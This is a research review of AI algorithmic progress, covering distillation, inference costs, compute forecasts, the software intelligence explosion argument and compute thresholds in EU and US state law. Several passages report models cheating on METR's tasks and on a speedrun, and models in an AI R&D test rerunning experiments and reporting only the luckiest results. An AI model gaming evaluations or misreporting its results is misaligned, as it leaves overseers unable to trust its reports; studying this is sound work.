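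Distillation helps developers catch up to the frontier faster without necessarily advancing it. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, and distillation can reproduce the resulting model with 10^24. The compute-equivalent gain is 10×, so applying distillation to a 10^25 FLOP run would imply an effective compute of 10^26. But no developer can distill a model as good as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, because there is no teacher that good to learn from. Epoch AI points out that effective compute doesn't work as a measure for distilled models for this reason.

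Frontier developers use distillation too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as common in the post-training of this year's leading models, and Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from the much larger GPT-4.5. A student model that needs less compute can leave a developer with more for reinforcement learning, which may then help the student outperform its teacher. In such cases, the training compute of the released model leaves out the large amount of compute used to train the teacher.

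### How far distillation helps followers

A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up if distillation made its training ten times as efficient and helped the leaders less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute such a company needs several-fold, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The direct evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Matching the distilled models' scores without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times or more on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI distrusts numbers that differ so much between two tests. It looked for distilled models that stayed close to their teachers on a wider range of tasks, but found only rough examples. Olmo 3,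 an open model, beat similar models while using a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seems to have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The first example concerns tokens and the second parameters, so neither translates directly into training compute.

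Collecting a teacher model's answers takes little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so generating those tokens took about 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or 3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. Companies can also collect answers from a rival's public service. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have gathered around 100 billion tokens.

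Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition math) | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

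The smallest student has 4% of its teacher's active parameters and keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH, but only 36% on AIME. Students also tend to be worse at recalling facts. A leading company can withhold its best models from the public, and companies that follow the leader still have to do their own reinforcement learning, because a model that only imitates another's answers isn't trained to correct its own mistakes.

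Followers can also copy published or leaked methods, but Epoch AI doubts that this favors them much, since leaders can copy followers' methods too. Distillation may partly explain why open models are still only about four months behind closed ones by Epoch AI's measure, but growth in the followers' own compute could also explain the small gap.

### The price of a fixed level of quality

Users pay for inference, and its cost can fall for reasons unrelated to cheaper training. The compute needed for an answer grows with the model's active parameters and the number of tokens it reads or generates. The price also depends on the cost of each operation and the seller's profit margin.

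A developer can make inference cheaper by spending more on training. In the earlier comparison of the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules, the best model for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP had 6 billion parameters and was trained on 370 billion tokens. By the same scaling law, a model with half as many parameters could reach the same loss with 880 billion tokens, using 19% more compute for training but half as much to run. A model with a quarter of the parameters would need about 4.1 trillion tokens and 2.8 times the training compute. Measured by training compute alone, efficiency would fall almost threefold, even though each generated token would take a quarter as much compute.

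The two kinds of efficiency also matter for different forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a future in which AI systems do AI research. In that future, inference efficiency determines how much research a fixed stock of chips can do.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the fall in prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer at the time, which gave the cost of running the whole benchmark. They then fitted

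ln(cost) = b0 + b1 × logit(score) + b2 × t

where logit(score) is the log-odds of a correct answer and t is the date in years. Cost at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−b2) each year. Their main sample kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Models included | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unbeaten models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Unbeaten open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
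| Unbeaten open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× (1.5×–6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4×–7.9×) |
| All open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 0.85× (0.4×–1.7×) | 1.9× (1.0×–3.6×) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues used open models to reduce the effect of falling profit margins, since any company can host an open model and competition keeps its price near cost. After also adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they estimated algorithmic progress at about 3× a year.

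The adjustment for hardware is a small source of error. It divides by 1.43, which treats a 30% annual improvement as a 30% fall in cost, but the cited source reports 30% more performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 gives about 3.5× a year, and using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% gives 3.1×.

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the GPQA estimate fell to 0.85×, which would mean no progress. They prefer the unbeaten models because a buyer who cares about cost would choose those, and developers of the other models may be aiming for speed or abilities these benchmarks don't test. That is a good reason to use the unbeaten models to estimate the best available price, but the result doesn't show that methods in general became three times as efficient each year.

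Their definition of algorithmic progress also includes better data and distillation, and Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main cause. Each time the largest models improve, developers can distill them into small models that reach scores only large ones used to reach. The pattern of price declines fits this account, since models in the top range of GPQA scores became 31 times cheaper a year, and those in the lowest range only 1.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason but also mention mixture-of-experts designs. Longer training of small models would have a similar effect, and nobody has separated these causes. If Byrnes is right, further declines in inference prices depend on continued growth in the training of large models, and the 3× annual progress would slow if that growth stopped.

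The 3× estimate for inference is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.7× for pretraining and the same as Anthropic's guess for post-training. The three figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't make any of them more reliable.

### Longer reasoning at run time

Although the price of reaching any given score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on their benchmarks grew between 3× and 18× a year. Newer models were often larger and generated many more tokens per question. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

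Training-compute figures exclude compute used at run time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, can answer with or without extended thinking, a setting that lets it reason at length first. Its parameters and training compute are the same either way, but it generates 10 to 20 times as many tokens with the setting on. Ho and Berg compared its scores in the two modes with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concluded that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total gain was 10×, each contributed a factor of about 3.2. An analyst who compares only training compute would credit the full 10× to better software, although part of it came from extra compute at run time.

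For GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. Among the unbeaten models, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year at a constant cost per run. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks, about 15% for the AIME-style problems and 19% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. These figures are correlations, and the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond were too few to show any effect of cost.

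Run-time compute is tiny for one answer but very large in total for a popular service. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 2.8 × 10^15 for one with 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The service would use as much compute as the training run after about 45 billion of the short answers or 2.3 billion of the long ones.

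## What uncertain inputs do to forecasts

Analysts often forecast AI progress by multiplying the annual growth of training compute by the annual rate of software progress. This gives the annual growth of effective compute, which they use to estimate when effective compute will reach some important level. Published estimates of the rate of software progress range from below 2× to above 50× a year, and whichever estimate they use compounds over each year of the forecast.

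Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a typical calculation. It projects that spending on training will grow 2.6× a year and compute per dollar 1.35×, so training compute will grow 3.5× a year. It puts software progress on useful tasks at 4.5× a year, a best guess from eyeballing recent gains. Multiplying compute growth by software progress gives about 16× a year.

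The next table uses fourfold annual growth in compute and three rates of software progress. The rates are the low end, center and high end of the 80% interval that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives for his guess.

| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Time to a million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 512× | 6.6 years |
| 10× | 40× | 64,000× | 3.7 years |
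| 50× | 200× | 8,000,000× | 2.6 years |

After three years, the highest forecast of effective compute is more than 15,000 times the lowest. The forecast dates for reaching a given level are much closer together, because even at the slowest rate effective compute grows tenfold in little more than a year. Uncertainty about compute has a much smaller effect, since Epoch AI's interval for compute growth, four to six times a year, produces only a 3.4-fold difference over three years.

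### When the two rates don't multiply

Multiplying the growth rate of compute by the rate of software progress assumes that software would improve just as fast if compute grew at a different speed. If some methods save more compute in larger training runs, part of the measured software progress came from the growth of compute and would stop if compute stopped growing.

Suppose an analyst measures software progress of 3× a year while compute grows 4× a year. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, that growth in compute would raise the Transformer's measured gain over the LSTM about 1.6× a year without any new invention. New methods and better data would account for the remaining 1.9×.

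The usual product of 12× a year is right as long as compute keeps growing fourfold a year. The forecast goes wrong when the forecaster changes one rate and leaves the other alone. If compute stopped growing, the usual method would give a 27-fold software gain over three years, but the true gain would be about 7-fold (1.9^3). The exact correction is uncertain because the 1.6× comes from very small training runs.

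Scale dependence could also make a forecaster expect faster progress. Forethought suggests that larger runs may make new groups of methods workable, including some that look useless today. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might then find much more to improve at 10^32 FLOP than at 10^27. No experiment has tested this possibility, which mainly weakens the case for projecting past rates of progress into a period of constant compute.

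### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take, with 2020 methods, to train an AI system as capable as a person. Her method is called biological anchors because she based her guesses on biology. One used the computing capacity of the human brain, and another used all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of the guesses and projected when developers would have that much effective compute. Her central date was around 2050.

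Her projection combined spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which quotes her reasoning. She started from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, in which the required compute halved every 16 months, and an older survey of six areas of computing, which found halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress because those results came from narrow problems with clear benchmarks that researchers could work on directly, whereas nobody could directly reduce the compute needed to train a system that didn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

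Her forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's later figures, Astral Codex Ten puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold, including 3× a year from software. It puts the total growth needed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Raising only the software rate in her forecast, from 1.3× to 3× a year, cuts the time from 22 years to 13, so the low software estimate explains nearly all of the difference.

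In 2022, Cotra moved her central date to 2040, and Ho believes her latest estimate falls in the 2030s. Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model in 2023 with a central date of 2043. When another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the central date moved to 2030.

The new date also depends on a disputed number. The widest interval for the 2024 estimate of software progress runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The same twelve orders of magnitude would take 16 years at the low end, which gives a date of 2036, and 5 years at the high end, which gives 2025. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research criticized the original model for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a range. Using a single value made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider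 most likely.

### Extrapolating capability directly

A forecaster can avoid relying on uncertain inputs by extending a trend in capability, such as METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years, whichever inputs cause the growth. Redwood Research found the trend surprisingly smooth even though the main source of gains had shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

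Direct extrapolation still needs a reliable measure of capability, which is getting harder to obtain. METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but found that it often cheated on the tasks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. At one doubling every seven months, those figures are 32 months of progress apart. METR considered neither figure robust.

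A trend in capability also doesn't show what would happen if one of its causes changed. METR (2026) points out that attributing faster progress to AI's own research contribution requires estimates of the human research and training compute also used. Forecasting the effect of a slowdown in compute requires the same estimates.

### A forecast with slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves according to a standard economic model of ideas:

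rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. After a while, with steady growth in E, this leads to

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experiments and final training runs keep the same shares of a developer's compute, then

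growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is again the elasticity of the horizon to effective compute. With their values of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, because it slows both training and research.

One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows after about 2028. The time horizon at 50% reliability then reaches one month of work in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longest for the most demanding milestones because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown. For example, if the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14, a milestone three doublings away would come 21 months late, and one six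 doublings away would come 42 months late.

The model assumes that experimental compute is the only input to research. That assumption rules out an explosion driven by AI researchers, so the forecast is not evidence against one. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small, but the extended model treats researchers as people whose numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, not as software that a company can copy.

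The model is hard to test against historical data because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its predictions with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, flattening slightly at the top. When they accounted for the flattening, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

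### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

Many forecasters worry less about a slowdown than about AI systems that improve their own software. The argument for a software intelligence explosion has four premises:

1. AI systems become able to do all, or nearly all, of the work of AI research.
2. Better software then produces more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones.
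3. Returns to research are greater than 1, so doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software.
4. No other input, such as compute or data, holds the process back.

If all four are true, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips.

The return to research, r, is the exponent in

A ∝ R^r

where A is software efficiency and R is all the research effort so far. Suppose that doubling A also doubles the amount of research done each month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, the second takes 8.5 months and the third 6. Continued forever, this would lead to infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, which no physical process could manage, but many could happen before some limit stopped it. If r is 0.5, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress fizzles out. Estimates in the literature fall on both sides of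 1.

Analysts estimate r, the return to research effort, by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use 3× a year for both. Their figure for effort roughly matches the growth in AI companies' staff and in the supply of chips. These inputs give an r of 1. If efficiency had grown 10× a year instead, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

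Scale dependence lowers the estimate of r, because larger training runs then produced some of the progress credited to researchers. If the 3× included 1.6× a year from larger runs, as in the earlier example, research produced only 1.9× and r was about 0.58.

Ho thinks software progress is faster than most studies of the explosion assumed, but that those studies also overstated how much research contributes to it. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before reviewing the evidence. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

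### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The simple version of the argument assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) replace this assumption with quantities that one could measure. Progress accelerates by itself, without more people or chips, if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

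Capability is measured here in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and doubling software efficiency is assumed to do the same. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15% more effort per point.

The actual response seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies had then found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, but engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

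The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and the engineers estimated their own productivity. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, the agents raise output about 1.7-fold, or 3% per point over the same 16 points. Both surveys also measure the effect on people's work, which is only part of research effort. But the 9% per point is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

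The required 15% is no more certain, because it depends on the 3× estimate of software progress. The next table applies the same formula to other rates. The last two columns assume that larger training runs contributed a factor of 1.6 to each year's progress.

| Measured software progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Return, with scale dependence | Gain needed, with scale dependence |
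|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 24% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.58 | 26% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.7 | 9% |
| 50× | 3.6 | 4% | 3.1 | 5% |

At 10× a year, a 9% response would be enough, which would reverse the conclusion. Correcting for scale dependence brings the requirement back to about 9%, too close to the response to settle the question. The table assumes that research effort grows 3× a year, but it may now be growing faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the estimated return and raise the requirement.

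### What could hold the loop back

Returns can also fall once the loop has started. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they make that step need almost no compute, the total falls by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts of progress because AI helps most where results are easy to check. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run.

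Compute for experiments is another possible limit. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so AI researchers might produce ideas faster than a company could test them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

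However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers who expected a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that work well within it, as academic groups already do. Ho suspects such methods are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found more already, but he accepts that a large number of very capable AI researchers might succeed.

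### A test of inventing training methods

The premise that AI can do AI research is the easiest to test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a post-training technique and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

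On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Its technique slowed training, and when training times were similar, it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, although their own reasoning included the fact that this would inflate the scores. This makes automated research less valuable because a person has to check everything.

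Coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle, because Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and had probably seen the paper in training, didn't match it either. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up.

The test covers one invention, so the 15% doesn't measure how much AI research a model can do in general. Models do better when the goal is a single number that a computer can check. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, though people had to remove the effects of cheating from its other results. Abilities are also changing quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research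 tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### Whether data will slow progress

Even if AI systems can do the research, they may lack the data to learn from. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be training on all usable public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Better filtering stretches the supply, but Cunningham and colleagues think it mostly gives a one-time boost. Reinforcement learning needs environments, and Redwood Research wrote in May 2025 that a shortage of useful ones was limiting the growth of reinforcement learning. If people have to build most of these environments, the supply will grow only as fast as developers can hire and pay them.

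Data and algorithms affect forecasts differently. Developers can reuse a new algorithm for free, and it can make every later training run more efficient. They accumulate training environments and expert answers by spending money, as they do chips. If much of the measured software progress came from buying data, that progress would slow when spending stopped growing, even with plenty of automated researchers.

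The reply is that AI systems can make and select the data themselves. A model can write a programming task and tests to grade solutions, try the task many times, and discard it if it is too easy or impossible. Making environments would then take compute instead of human labor. Ho adds that progress through better data may depend less on larger training runs than progress through new architectures has. Better environments alone might therefore be enough for an explosion.

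Automated data works best in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research is programming, so AI systems might speed up their own development without improving as quickly at work whose results are hard to grade. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only on tasks with easily checked results than across all tasks. For other skills, the only source of data may be slow experiments in the real world. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, also raises this possible bottleneck. It would matter less if models trained on checkable tasks could apply what they learn to other tasks.

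## Compute thresholds when training becomes more efficient

A compute threshold limits a law to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. Such a threshold also depends on an assumption about software progress, because the number in the law stays fixed while the compute needed for any given capability falls. How quickly the law goes out of date therefore depends on the rate of software progress, and uncertainty about that rate also makes forecasts unreliable.

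### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can produce language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.

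Both European thresholds allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because it does just one task. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, such as its number of parameters or the size of its dataset, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains.

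Three American states use a line of 10^26 operations:

| Law | Line | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower channels | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety protocols | Takes effect in January 2027 |
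| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to California's, plus yearly outside audits | Signed in July 2026, audits from 2028 |

In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state their risk assessments, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York uses the same revenue figure to decide which developers must publish protocols.

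The United States has no federal compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used 10^26, but the government has since rescinded it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a newer order from the Trump administration sets up a voluntary scheme and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to choose a figure. Several bills in Congress would impose mandatory rules, but none has become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

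### What counts toward the total

The European and Californian totals both include more than pretraining compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers count the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. California also counts integer operations, so a developer can't get below the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

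These additions can determine whether a law covers a model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. If its developer then used another 60% of that amount for reinforcement learning, the total would be just over 10^25 FLOP, putting the model above the European threshold.

What to count is less clear when a company builds on someone else's model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) reads SB 53 as including the original model's compute when another company fine-tunes it. That company may not know the figure. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen. Curl adds that under this reading the law might even cover Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, if it fine-tuned the model for customer service. He suggests counting the original model's compute but exempting companies without a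 substantial AI development business.

In Europe, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Fine-tuning a model takes about as much compute per token as pretraining it, so the two can be compared by their token counts. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. A single pass over those tokens would exceed a third of the original compute only if Alibaba had pretrained the models on fewer than 12 billion tokens, and production models use trillions. Post-training can therefore change a model's abilities a great deal with far less compute than the cutoff.

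Distillation creates a larger gap. If a teacher model generates the training text, the European total includes the compute used to generate it, but that is usually a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the teacher, as it was with R1. PPC Land does not list the teacher's training among the stages that count. Curl considers it an open question whether that training counts in California, and warns that a developer could train a very large teacher and distill it into a smaller model that has frontier capabilities but falls below the threshold.

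New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models. The March 2026 amendment removed that provision and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Counting the teacher's compute would cause other problems. One teacher can have thousands of students, and even a tiny model that sorts customer emails would be assigned a total above 10^26. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes how the original New York text limited the provision to students with similar capabilities. Applying that limit would have required officials to measure capabilities as well as compute.

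### How far a fixed line drifts

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have some dangerous capability. If software improves 3× a year, a developer can reach the same capability three years later with 10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10× a year, the developer needs 10^22 FLOP. The next table converts these amounts into chips and money, assuming H100s run at 40% of their peak and cost $3 an hour each, about the price paid for a nanochat run.

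| | Training compute | H100s needed for a 29-day run | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law was written | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $21 million |
| Three years later, at 3× a year | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 370 | $770,000 |
| Three years later, at 10× a year | 10^22 FLOP | 10 | $21,000 |

Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. If training efficiency improved 10× a year, the compute needed for the capability would fall to the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP after two years. From then on, the Commission wouldn't even presume that a model with that capability was general-purpose. At 3× a year, the fall to 10^23 FLOP would take a little over four years.

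The relevant rate is the rate of catch-up progress. After three years, Scher's forecast of 20× a year would reduce the compute requirement to about 10^21 FLOP, but the requirements implied by the two ends of his 80% interval would differ by a factor of a million.

Older estimates of efficiency gains make the problem look much smaller. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's fixed threshold will miss powerful new models trained with less compute while still flagging older, inefficient ones. But it assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which matches the old AlexNet result. At that rate, the required compute would fall less than fivefold in three years, compared with 27-fold if efficiency tripled every year.

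### Two purposes that need opposite revisions

How much the drift matters depends on what a threshold is for. Regulators may want to find the most capable models at a given time, because new and poorly understood abilities tend to appear in them first. Or they may want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Efficiency gains do little to weaken a threshold meant to identify the leading models. If all the leading developers adopt the same better method, the models with the most training compute should still be the most capable. But the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many others. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

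Efficiency is the main problem for a compute threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger. A later model that reaches the same dangerous capability with a thousandth of the compute is just as dangerous as the first model to reach it, but the law does not apply to the later model because its training compute is below the threshold.

After three years, a 10^25 threshold meant to track the frontier should have risen 125-fold, to about 1.25 × 10^27. If it were meant to mark a fixed level of danger, it should have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 or lower. Those values differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

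Existing laws combine the two. The EU's definition of systemic risk is partly relative, since it compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. California's law is aimed at catastrophic risk, but its compute threshold covers only the largest training runs. According to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and the state may then need more legislation.

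### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and would use it only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer has to do. Compute is useful as a filter because it tends to rise with capability and outsiders can verify it. A developer can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate. This lets SB 53 cover developers who have only begun a training run above the threshold, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes.

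A first filter can flag too many models without doing much harm, because later tests will clear the safe ones. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody is then legally required to test it, and efficiency gains cause this error. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The example also shows that training compute is a poor indicator of how well a developer has protected a model against misuse, a limit unrelated to efficiency.

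Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other measures. The Commission, for example, can designate models on other grounds. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now, and says it may later take benchmarks into account.

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, expects compute thresholds, as governments have written them, to fail to reduce risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so lawmakers can't predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Better data, post-training and extra compute at run time can improve a model without adding much to its training compute.

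Later evidence supports her doubts about smaller models. For example, gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3, although the two took similar amounts of training compute. However, Mertens and colleagues found that compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. That is enough to justify using compute as a filter for the leading models, which doesn't require knowing how much compute makes a model dangerous.

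The threshold still has to be well below the largest training runs, because leading models can now differ a lot in compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates would put GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, almost exactly at California's threshold, so a small error in counting its compute could determine whether the law applied.

### Who benefits from cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) gives a reason to watch the largest developers even as capabilities spread. It argues that greater efficiency lets more people afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect) and also gives every developer, including the largest, a better model from the same investment (the performance effect).

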